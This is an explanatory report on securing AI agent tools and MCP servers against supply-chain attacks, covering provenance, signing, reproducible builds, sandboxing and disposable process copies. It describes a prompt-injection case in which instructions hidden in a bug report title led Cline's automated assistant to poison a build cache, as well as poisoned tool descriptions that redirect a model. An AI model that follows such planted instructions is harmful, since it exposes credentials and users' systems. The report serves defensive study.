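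Zhu and Wang's reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, the gate controlled requests to start Docker containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start request. Zhu and Wang designed the cases themselves, so the results mainly show that the reference version follows its rules. The gate also has to rely on the provider's records. If those records omit the administrator role, the gate will release the server to the agent.

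## How provenance is verified and where it fails

When the calendar tool's publisher releases version 1.5, the gate can show a reviewer which files changed. But the files do not show who changed them or whether the package matches the code in the publisher's public repository. Provenance can supply evidence on both points. Each piece of evidence covers one step between the programmer's work and the file the user downloads, and attackers have found ways around most of this evidence.

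### From a commit to an approval

Suppose the publisher builds the package on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. A complete chain of evidence would then come about like this:

1. A programmer commits the new code to the repository. The commit identifier fixes the exact source files.
2. The build service fetches that commit, follows the instructions in a workflow file and produces a package.
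3. The service computes the package's SHA-256 digest, `4ad97c10...813f`.
4. The service writes an attestation, a statement that links this digest to the commit, the workflow and the service itself.
5. The service signs the attestation, and a public log records the signature.
6. The user's gate verifies the evidence and compares it with a policy that specifies the expected repository, workflow and build service.

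The attestation might contain these entries (the identifiers are illustrative):

```
package:   calendar-1.5.tgz
digest:    sha256:4ad97c10...813f
source:    code.example/calendar/tool, commit 71be20c4...
workflow:  release.yml on branch main
builder:   the hosted build service
```

The general format of provenance comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how people and machines produce software. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which lists files and their digests, and a predicate, which contains claims about them. The framework also lets a project's owner sign a layout in advance, listing the required steps and who may carry out each one. Every step then produces a signed record of its input and output files. If somebody alters a file between testing and packaging, the digests in the two records won't match.

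SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from OpenSSF, defines what a build attestation should contain and how well the build service must protect it. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build cannot influence another and the steps of a build cannot access the signing key.

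With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a long-lived signing key. The build creates a temporary key pair and proves its identity with a token from the build service. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the build's repository and workflow. The build discards the private key after signing, so an attacker who breaks in later can't steal it.

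Users will verify the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the build signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, can supply it by recording when each signature arrived. The log is a Merkle tree, so a verifier can confirm that it contains an entry by combining the entry's digest with about log₂ *n* others, where *n* is the number of entries. For a billion entries, that is about 30 digests. The log can't prevent a wrongful signature, but publishers who monitor it can discover signatures made in their name that they didn't make.

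| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier | The exact source files | Whether the source is safe |
| Package digest | The exact bytes of the package | How those bytes came about |
| Build attestation | Which service built the package, and from which commit | Whether an intruder interfered with the build |
| Signature | Which identity signed the attestation | Whether somebody else was using that identity |
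| Log entry | When the signature was made public | Whether anyone looks at the log |
| Policy check | That the package comes from the expected repository and builder | Whether the user expected the right ones |

A gate can check the whole chain before it shows version 1.5 to a reviewer:

```
ready_for_review(package, attestation, policy):
    if there is no attestation:                              refuse
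    if the signature or certificate does not verify:         refuse
    if the public log has no matching entry:                 refuse
    if SHA256(package) differs from attestation.digest:      refuse
    if attestation.source is not policy.source:              refuse
    if attestation.workflow is not policy.workflow:          refuse
    if attestation.builder is not policy.builder:            refuse
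    pass the package to the reviewer
```

Without the three policy lines, an attacker could build a harmful package in their own repository and attach valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) notes that few organizations can verify every attestation for all their dependencies. It describes how a trusted verifier can instead do this once and sign a summary that others can check. A company's security team could issue such summaries for its employees' gates.

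### XZ Utils and reproducible builds

A commit identifier refers to the source in a repository, which programmers can read, while a package digest refers to the package that users run. The source and the package usually have different digests because a build compiles, combines or compresses the source. Even if a tool needs no compiling, its publisher can upload a package with files that are not in the repository. The grant contains the package's digest, so the provenance has to connect that digest to the source.

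In the XZ Utils case, the attacker exploited this difference. A maintainer who used the name Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the compression library in February and March 2024. The back door consisted of two parts:

- The public repository contained the harmful code, disguised as compressed files for testing the library.
- The release archives also contained an altered build script, `build-to-host.m4`, which was not in the repository.

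When someone built the library from a release archive under the right conditions, the script extracted the code from the test files and added it to the library. On some Linux systems, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads this library. The back door let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on those servers. Someone who built the library from the repository alone would have received the test files but not the back door.

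The maintainer signed the archives with his own key, so a signature check would have passed. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the back door in late March because SSH logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the back door had reached several test versions of Linux distributions but few of the stable ones.

Reproducible builds can help expose such differences. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. Let *s* be the source, *e* the build environment, including the compiler and its settings, and *d* the digest of the published package. Anyone can then test whether

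*H*(build(*s*, *e*)) = *d*.

Developers first have to remove accidental differences between builds, such as the time of the build or the order in which a computer lists files. If several independent builders then get the same digest, an attacker could have falsified the package only by compromising all of them, or something they share, such as the source or the compiler.

An honest builder who started from the XZ Utils release archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, while one who started from the repository would have produced a clean library and found a mismatch. However, XZ's archives routinely contained generated files that were not in the repository, so a difference in itself would not have looked suspicious. A hosted build avoids this problem by creating the archive from a commit. Jia Tan could still have committed the altered script, but it would then have been public.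 Even that might not have exposed the back door, since the disguised test files were in the repository for about five weeks before Freund's discovery.

### Stolen publishing credentials

A package registry normally accepts a new release from anyone who holds the publisher's credentials. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant. According to The Hacker News, the release differed from a genuine one only in its `package.json` file. An added line made npm install OpenClaw, an agent program, on the user's computer.

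The release was available for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the added line did not start its background service. But the attacker could just as easily have installed something harmful.

The token may have leaked through Cline's own AI agent. The security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that an attacker could hide instructions in the title of a bug report, and the project's automated assistant would follow them. The assistant could then fill a shared build cache with junk and plant harmful files there. When the nightly release job loaded those files, the attacker could obtain the publishing credentials. The Hacker News reports that an unknown attacker exploited this weakness.

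A digest-bound grant for the previous version would not have covered 2.3.0. But npm runs an added install script during installation, possibly before the gate checks anything. The gate therefore has to check a package before npm installs it, or npm has to ignore install scripts.

Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's `agent-framework`, a Python toolkit for building agents, installed a startup hook, a file that Python processes every time it starts. The hook collected cloud credentials even if no program imported the toolkit. If a user installed the package in the same Python environment as an approved calendar tool, starting the calendar tool would have run the hook too. Giving each tool its own environment prevents this.

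PyPI quarantined the first of these releases, version 1.26.1, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded 1.26.2. Removing a bad package therefore does not end the attack. The security company CloudSEK, quoted by Business Standard, warns that copied credentials can remain usable for weeks or months unless their owners replace them.

With trusted publishing, the registry replaces the long-lived token with a short-lived one that the build service issues to a particular workflow through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity online. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm began supporting trusted publishing in July 2025 and ended its classic tokens in December 2025. The Cline attack came two months later, so npm evidently still accepted other kinds of token. Cline then moved its publishing to OIDC. Plate recommends that publishers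 also disable publishing with traditional tokens, because otherwise a thief could still publish with a stolen one.

### A hijacked build with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of widely used JavaScript libraries, without stealing a long-lived credential. The releases came from TanStack's own build process and had valid attestations. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, calls them the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

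The SLSA project's analysis describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the repository. A workflow that measures the size of the code automatically ran the attacker's contribution with the main repository's privileges.
2. This code put harmful files into a cache that several workflows shared, under the key that the release workflow would later use.
3. The release workflow loaded the files. They read the workflow's OIDC token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

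InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The malware, a worm that spread by stealing credentials from build systems, reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

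Every entry in the attestations was correct, including TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A gate with the strictest policy for those three entries would have accepted the packages, because the attacker's code was running inside the expected workflow.

Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, which detected the attack, described the attestations as Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this and rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is convincing because the attacker got in by using one build to poison another's cache, which Level 3 forbids. An attestation that names a builder does not prove that the builder isolates its builds, so the verifier has to check that separately.

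Level 3 would have blocked this route but not every attack on a build. On GitHub, developers can reach that level by running the build through a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Anyone relying on the build must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow. And if the source already contains harmful code, an isolated build will still turn it into a package.

Two other checks could have exposed the TanStack releases. A rebuild from the same commit on separate machines would not have used the poisoned cache, so if the builds were reproducible, its digests would have differed from the published ones. The workflow runs that published the packages also ended in failure, because a test step had found a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but ordinary verification tools don't check whether the run failed.

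A digest-bound grant would have blocked all 84 versions at first, since none had an approved digest. They could still have received permissions later if a reviewer had checked the attestation, found everything in it correct, and signed a new grant.

### Dishonest maintainers

A maintainer who is allowed to publish can still deliberately release harmful code, even with a better build service and a safer login. SLSA's Source Track addresses part of this problem by recording how each commit entered the repository, for example whether a second person reviewed it and whether the repository enforced a review requirement. A gate could refuse releases whose source lacks this evidence, so that a dishonest maintainer would need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

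One person may also control both accounts. Before Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils, several little-known accounts pressed the original maintainer to accept help, and many researchers suspect that those accounts and Jia Tan's belonged to the same operation.

Many MCP servers may have no second person to review changes. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* found that 84% of MCP packages with a known number of maintainers list only one. A single listed account can belong to a company with many employees, so the figure overstates how many projects depend on one person. But a rule requiring two reviewers would probably exclude a large share of these packages, including many with honest maintainers.

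### Replayed old versions

A signature normally stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the signed software. If version 1.4 of the calendar tool has a known flaw, an attacker who controls the download server can offer it to new users as the latest version, and its digest, signature and attestation will all be genuine.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, deals with this by signing information about the whole collection of releases. It divides the work among four sets of keys:

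| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for every role |
| Targets | The list of available files with their digests |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists |
| Timestamp | A short-lived pointer to the current snapshot |

Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. A client remembers the highest number it has seen and rejects anything lower, so an attacker cannot replay an older list. An attacker can still block new lists, but the client refuses to continue once the timestamp expires, perhaps after a day. A new client has no earlier number to compare against, but the expiry date still limits how old a list it will accept.

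With The Update Framework (TUF), the publisher can keep the root and targets keys offline, so someone who breaks into the download server can't sign a list that contains a new harmful file. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys that verifiers need. TUF shows which release is current but not whether it is safe, so a malicious release from an authorized publisher would appear on the list like any other.

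Existing users don't need TUF to block a replay if their gate has revoked the grant for version 1.4, but people installing the tool for the first time have no record of that revocation.

### Missing attestations

A verifier that checks every attestation correctly can still fail if it accepts packages that have none. Somebody with a stolen token can upload a package without any provenance, and the verifier would accept it because there is no false statement to detect.

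npm has offered Sigstore attestations to all publishers only since October 2023, according to SecureWorld, and many packages still have none. Instead of applying a strict rule that refuses all of these packages, the gate can check whether a package's earlier releases had attestations. If versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the calendar tool came with attestations and 1.5 does not, the gate should refuse 1.5 and show the user the reason. Plate similarly advises users to watch for a sudden absence of attestations. The package manager pnpm has an optional setting that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones.

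A legitimate publisher may lose its attestations by changing build services. It should then announce the change outside the new package, because whoever made the package also controls any explanation inside it.

### Trust on first use

A user who has just found a tool has no earlier release to compare it with. Many systems accept whatever they see first and check only for later changes, a policy called trust on first use. SSH clients commonly ask the user whether to accept a server's key on the first connection, then warn if the key changes. If an attacker intercepts that first connection and the user accepts the key, the client stores the attacker's key and would later warn about the real one.

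Pinning a tool's digest has the same weakness. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, describe a scanner at the small firm Workloft that stores a SHA-256 digest of each accepted tool's name, description and schema. They note that if a server was poisoned before the first scan, the scanner may record its poisoned tools as good. To reduce this risk, the scanner also searches the text for suspicious instructions. It found all 20 harmful samples they planted and flagged none of 42 real tools, but they acknowledge that a harmful instruction in ordinary language could still get through.

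AI models can make the first choice riskier. As *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) explains, a model writing code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name and put malicious code there, so the first version the user sees is already harmful.

In November 2026 the security company OX Security published *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 software components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports three findings about MCP servers:

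- OX found an identifiable source owner for 70%, compared with 93% of npm packages.
- 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls.
- 82% were malicious in the first version that OX observed.

The last figure probably describes only the servers that OX had already flagged, although the magazine's wording seems to apply it to all MCP servers. That would mean most MCP servers are malicious, which is hard to believe. The study's figures on types of attack also cover only flagged servers. For example, OX found planted instructions or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of them. The other two figures may also refer to that group.

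If the 82% describes flagged servers, OX saw a clean version before a harmful one in at most 18% of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some servers may have been harmless before OX began collecting data, which it did from July to October 2026. OX sells security products, and its definition of "malicious" affects the result. Still, the finding suggests that a check for changes would miss most of the harmful servers in the sample.

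The other findings suggest that provenance could not always fill the gap. If a server has no identifiable source owner, the user has no obvious repository to name in a policy. If the publisher runs the server, the user has no package to compare with an attestation and would need other evidence, such as hardware attestation.

For a first approval, the user should get the expected repository from an independent source, such as the website of the company whose service the tool connects to, which at least lets them reject impostors. A link in the package itself doesn't help, because an impostor can link to its own repository.

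### Pinning a digest or trusting a signer

A grant tied to a trusted signer and a grant tied to a digest work the same way for an unchanged release but differently for updates.

| Release | Grant tied to a digest | Grant tied to a signer |
|---|---|---|
| The approved release, unchanged | Runs | Runs |
| An update signed by the approved signer | Waits until somebody approves it | Runs immediately |
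| An update without a valid signature | Waits until somebody approves it | Does not run |

If somebody steals the signer's key, the user has to stop trusting it. That also blocks the old, unchanged release unless a reliable log shows that it was signed before the theft. A grant tied to the release's digest isn't affected.

Tying a grant to the signer allows a signed security fix to be installed without waiting for review, but it would have admitted the TanStack packages just as quickly.

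Whether the gate blocks an update that the publisher did not sign depends on whose signature it requires. The npm registry signs every package it distributes, so Cline 2.3.0 would have passed a check of the registry's signature. The gate has to require a signature tied to the publisher's own identity, and a stolen registry token must not unlock that identity. Then the signer rule is stricter than the digest rule, because a careless reviewer cannot approve a package that lacks the publisher's signature.

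It makes sense to use both for most tools. The gate requires a valid signature before it offers an update for review, then runs only the digest that the reviewer approves. A grant tied to the signer alone is reasonable for a text formatter that has no access to files or the network, since even a harmful release could do little. The calendar tool also needs the review. If its reviewer approves every update that has a valid attestation, the review only adds a short delay, and the user is in effect trusting the signer alone.

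## Limiting what approved code can do

Suppose the calendar tool's publisher hides a function in version 1.5 that steals private files. The publisher commits the code, builds it on a hosted service and signs the result, so the provenance is accurate. If the reviewer overlooks the function, the new digest goes into the grant and matches on every later run. The user then depends on the grant's limits on operations, files and hosts.

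### A broad and a narrow grant

The harm the hidden function can do depends on how much access the grant allows. Under a broad grant, the calendar tool runs with all the user's privileges, as local MCP servers normally do, and holds a login with full access to every calendar. A narrow grant lets it read its own program files, contact `api.calendar.example` and use a read-only login for the work calendar.

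| Attempted harm | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the user's SSH keys | Succeeds | Fails, because the tool cannot read them |
| Send appointments to a stranger's server | Succeeds | Fails, because the tool cannot connect to it |
| Delete events | Succeeds | Fails, because the calendar service refuses |
| Report false appointments | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The read-only login prevents the deletions because the calendar service enforces it and the tool's code cannot change that. The limit on hosts would not prevent them.

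Neither grant prevents false answers. A reply could contain text that leads the model to misuse another tool, so the possible damage also depends on the agent's other grants.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested three levels of access with a server they wrote to steal an SSH key. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. In the strictest setup, it could not read the key. Blocking only the network is weaker protection because the server could still put the key in its reply to the model, which might pass it on through another tool.

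Some systems also have each tool declare the access it needs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) combines the declaration with the grant in a rule called privilege boundedness:

effective permissions ⊆ permissions granted to the agent ∩ permissions declared by the tool.

If the calendar tool declares only network access, it cannot read the user's files, even if the agent is allowed to. This limits the damage when an honest publisher's tool has a bug or an attacker takes it over while it runs. A dishonest publisher can declare more access, so the user still has to limit what they grant.

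### Enforcing the limits from outside the tool

AgentBound enforces limits on an MCP server from outside the server's code. It starts from a manifest, here a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The list uses a fixed vocabulary modeled on the permissions of Android phones. Starting a server involves four steps:

1. AgentBound reads the server's manifest.
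2. The user narrows each kind of access to particular folders, hosts or environment variables. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and variables.
4. A firewall in the container blocks every connection except those to approved hosts.

Bühler and colleagues had a language model write manifests for 296 popular servers. It found that 83.1% needed the network, 79.6% needed environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. Refusing any one of these kinds of access entirely would break most servers, so the protection has to come from limiting access to named folders or hosts.

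The generated manifests were fairly accurate. Bühler and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy as judged by the servers' developers, but only 21 of 96 requests produced a verdict (17 manifests accepted, 4 rejected). A comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers is more informative. The generated and handwritten manifests agreed on 787 of 816 entries, and 23 of the 29 differences were permissions missing from the generated manifest. A missing permission may stop a tool from working, but it does not give the tool too much access.

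In tests with four known malicious or vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped two. In another set of ten, it stopped six completely, one in part and three not at all. The attacks that got through either stayed within the permitted access or only manipulated the model. One of them used a tool's description to try to redirect another tool's payments.

In Bühler and colleagues' measurements, the container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup and an average of less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards.

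AgentBound's firewall has two gaps. AgentBound installs the server's package before turning the firewall on, so an installation script can contact any host, although it runs inside the container. Running an approved snapshot instead would avoid this. The firewall also filters by IP address, using addresses that AgentBound looks up at the start. Hosting companies often serve many websites from one address, so allowing one site may allow others. MCP Armor, a small open-source program for confining tools, has a wider gap on Linux, where the kernel feature it uses restricts connections by port and not by host name. A rule for one host on port 443 therefore also permits other hosts on that port.

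MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta released in May 2026, enforces its rules in the Linux kernel using eBPF, a technique for loading small, checked programs into a running kernel. When a tool tries to open a file, start a program or connect to a host, the kernel first runs the matching check and blocks the action if the policy does not allow it. MCPGuard-Dynamic can also apply the policy separately to each call, so a tool might have access to one folder during one call and a different folder during the next.

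Both systems depend on the kernel, and AgentBound also depends on its container software. Rashidi cites a flaw, since patched, in a widely used container component that let a specially made container reach the host's files. Rashidi also found that none of the enforcement mechanisms reviewed deals with mistakes in the policy. If the user approves the whole home directory, either system will allow access to all of it.

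### Data sent to a permitted host

A list of permitted hosts does not control what a tool sends to them. Suppose a tool uses an outside service to extract text from scanned invoices. The user has to permit that service, but hidden code in the tool could also send it a salary sheet. This is most dangerous with services such as cloud storage, where an attacker may also have an account and could collect the data.

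*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested this with MCPGuard-Dynamic, using policies that allowed only what the task required. An agent made six calls that involved personnel, board, finance and public documents. The four configurations with kernel rules blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial. But in every trial of all seven configurations, a signed tool leaked documents from earlier calls by sending them to the permitted text-extraction service. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, because it controls only where a program may connect, not which documents it sends there.

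The researchers then used a language model to generate more harmful versions of a note-reading tool. They signed each one and kept the 91 that returned the same output as the clean tool and disclosed private data when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted hosts, the type of limit that AgentBound and MCPGuard-Dynamic apply, had these results:

| Where the harmful version sent the data | Versions | Stopped |
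|---|---|---|
| To an attacker's host that the policy did not list | 71 | 71 |
| To a host that the policy permitted | 20 | 0 |

The overall rate of 78% is a poor guide to real attacks, because it depends on how many versions of each type the researchers generated. An attacker who expects a list of permitted hosts has good reason to use one of them.

### Disposable copies

The study's remedy, germline execution, limits the data that the tool's code receives. Somebody first labels each piece of data, for example as finance or personnel, and decides which labels each recipient may see. A recipient can be an outside service or the agent itself. Let *X* be the data in a call, *ℓ*(*x*) the labels of item *x*, and *c*(*d*) the labels that recipient *d* may see. The data that *d* may see are then

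*V*(*d*) = {*x* ∈ *X* : *ℓ*(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)}.

A trusted program called the broker uses these sets to handle each call:

1. It keeps a clean process that has loaded the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. It groups the recipients so that all members of a group may see the same data.
3. It makes one copy of the clean process for each group and gives the copy only that group's data.
4. It delivers a request to an outside service only if the request comes from the copy for that service's group.
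5. It ends each copy when the copy's work is done.

Suppose a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet. The text-extraction service is allowed to read only finance data, but the agent is allowed to read both documents.

| | Copy for the service | Copy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data received | Invoice | Invoice and salary sheet |
| Requests to the service | The broker sends them | The broker compares them with the first copy's requests but does not send them |
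| Final result | The broker discards it | The broker returns it to the agent |

If the second copy makes the same request as the first, the broker gives it the reply that the first copy received, so it still gets the extracted text. If hidden code adds the salary sheet to the request, the two requests differ, and the broker returns an empty placeholder and records the mismatch. The service receives only what the first copy sent, and that copy never had the salary sheet.

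Ending the copies also prevents a tool from keeping data in memory for a later call. A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a login session, can store it with the broker, which keeps data with different permitted recipients in separate storage.

The broker forms the groups from a list of destinations that the tool declares in advance. If the broker made a copy only when the tool tried to contact a service, whether a request arrived could reveal one bit of secret data per call. In a test, the service recovered all 64 bits of a secret number in 64 calls under that alternative, and none when the destinations were declared in advance.

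### Results of the copy experiment

The researchers wrote 51 attack cases and ran each one three times under each of six conditions, for 153 runs per condition. They put random markers in the protected documents and counted a disclosure whenever a marker reached a recipient that was not allowed to see it. The second, third and fourth conditions below each add a protection to the previous one.

| Condition | Runs with a detected disclosure | Share |
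|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and approved publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| Labels on the tool's replies added | 108 | 70.6% |
| Limits on files and hosts added | 51 | 33.3% |
| New process for every call added | 15 | 9.8% |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Separate disposable copies for different recipients | 0 | 0% |

Limits on files and hosts cut disclosures by more than half, so they are worth having even though they leave a third of the runs unprotected. Dividing the data between separate copies prevented disclosure in the remaining 9 runs and by all 91 generated versions.

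Legitimate work continued in every condition. In another test, a language model chose the tool calls for seven document tasks and completed them all with disposable copies. Four official MCP servers, called 780 times with their code unchanged, gave the same results as before except for the current time.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds. The official servers had median times of 39 to 110 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 18 milliseconds without the copies. These delays are small compared with the time a language model usually takes to choose a call.

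The broker recorded a mismatch in only 12 of the 153 attack runs. In most of the others, the hidden code ran in a copy that had nothing forbidden to send, so the attack failed without causing a mismatch. After a mismatch, the broker can repeat the run to check that the forbidden data caused it. That evidence identifies the release by its hash, so a gate could use it to revoke the grant.

### What the copies assume and leave out

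*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* includes a proof that a service receives nothing that depends on data it may not see. The proof covers any code the publisher might write, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The kernel, the broker and the signature check work correctly, and the copies can communicate only through the broker.
- The clean process contains no user data.
- The labels are correct, and so are the rules about who may see what.
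- The name of the function, its arguments and the names of the documents are public.

The last assumption is easy to violate because the model writes the arguments, and every copy receives them. If the model puts a salary in a search query instead of passing the salary sheet as a labeled document, the copies do not protect the salary. Labeling is also a lot of work on an ordinary computer, where most files have no labels.

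The proof does not cover timing, so a tool could still signal data by choosing when to send a request. The broker runs the copies one after another, which reduced one such channel from about 40 bits per second to at most 0.61. At 0.61 bits per second, a tool signaling continuously could still leak a 256-bit key in about seven minutes.

Remote tools cannot run in copies, because their code is on somebody else's server. The broker must therefore treat each reply as if it contained everything the server was ever allowed to receive. This is safe but blocks some legitimate uses. In one test, it blocked three public posts by an honest tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

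The copies also don't prevent harmful actions. A calendar tool with full account access could still delete every event, because a request to delete an event need not contain any secret data. Preventing this still requires limiting the tool's permissions.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defense, and they could count only disclosures that their test detected. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the design than the experiment, which mainly shows that the prototype follows the design and leaves ordinary tools usable.

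### Running a tool under observation

Disposable copies and narrow grants limit what a harmful tool can do after approval. A runtime audit tries to detect harmful behavior earlier by running the tool in isolation and checking whether it does anything outside its stated purpose. Unlike a code review, an audit does not require readable code.

Kan and colleagues tried this on tools from the ETUDE attack. The auditor raised an alert in all 30 audits of malicious versions and in none of the 30 audits of benign ones, and every tool completed its normal task. The 60 audits were repeated runs on a few programs, and the malicious versions covered three harmful operations, each in readable and unreadable code. The result is still encouraging because the code scanner they tested had let most of the unreadable malicious updates through.

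An audit can only detect what happens while it is running. In another test, Kan and colleagues used two versions of a tool that did nothing harmful under the test conditions. The auditor approved them in all ten audits, but they carried out the harmful operation in all ten ordinary runs. Testing under more varied conditions would catch some of these cases, but nobody can try every condition.

More tests also take more time. In a separate trial with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average, about six times as long as a code review by a language model, and cost less than one cent in model fees. Audits are far too slow to repeat before every call, but the digest identifies the exact version that the auditor tested, so a gate can run them once per release and store the result with the digest.

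The audit can also help the user write a narrow grant, because it shows which files and hosts the tool needs for its normal work. If the calendar tool contacts only `api.calendar.example` during the audit, the grant can permit that host alone. Hidden code that the audit missed could not then send the user's appointments to any other host.
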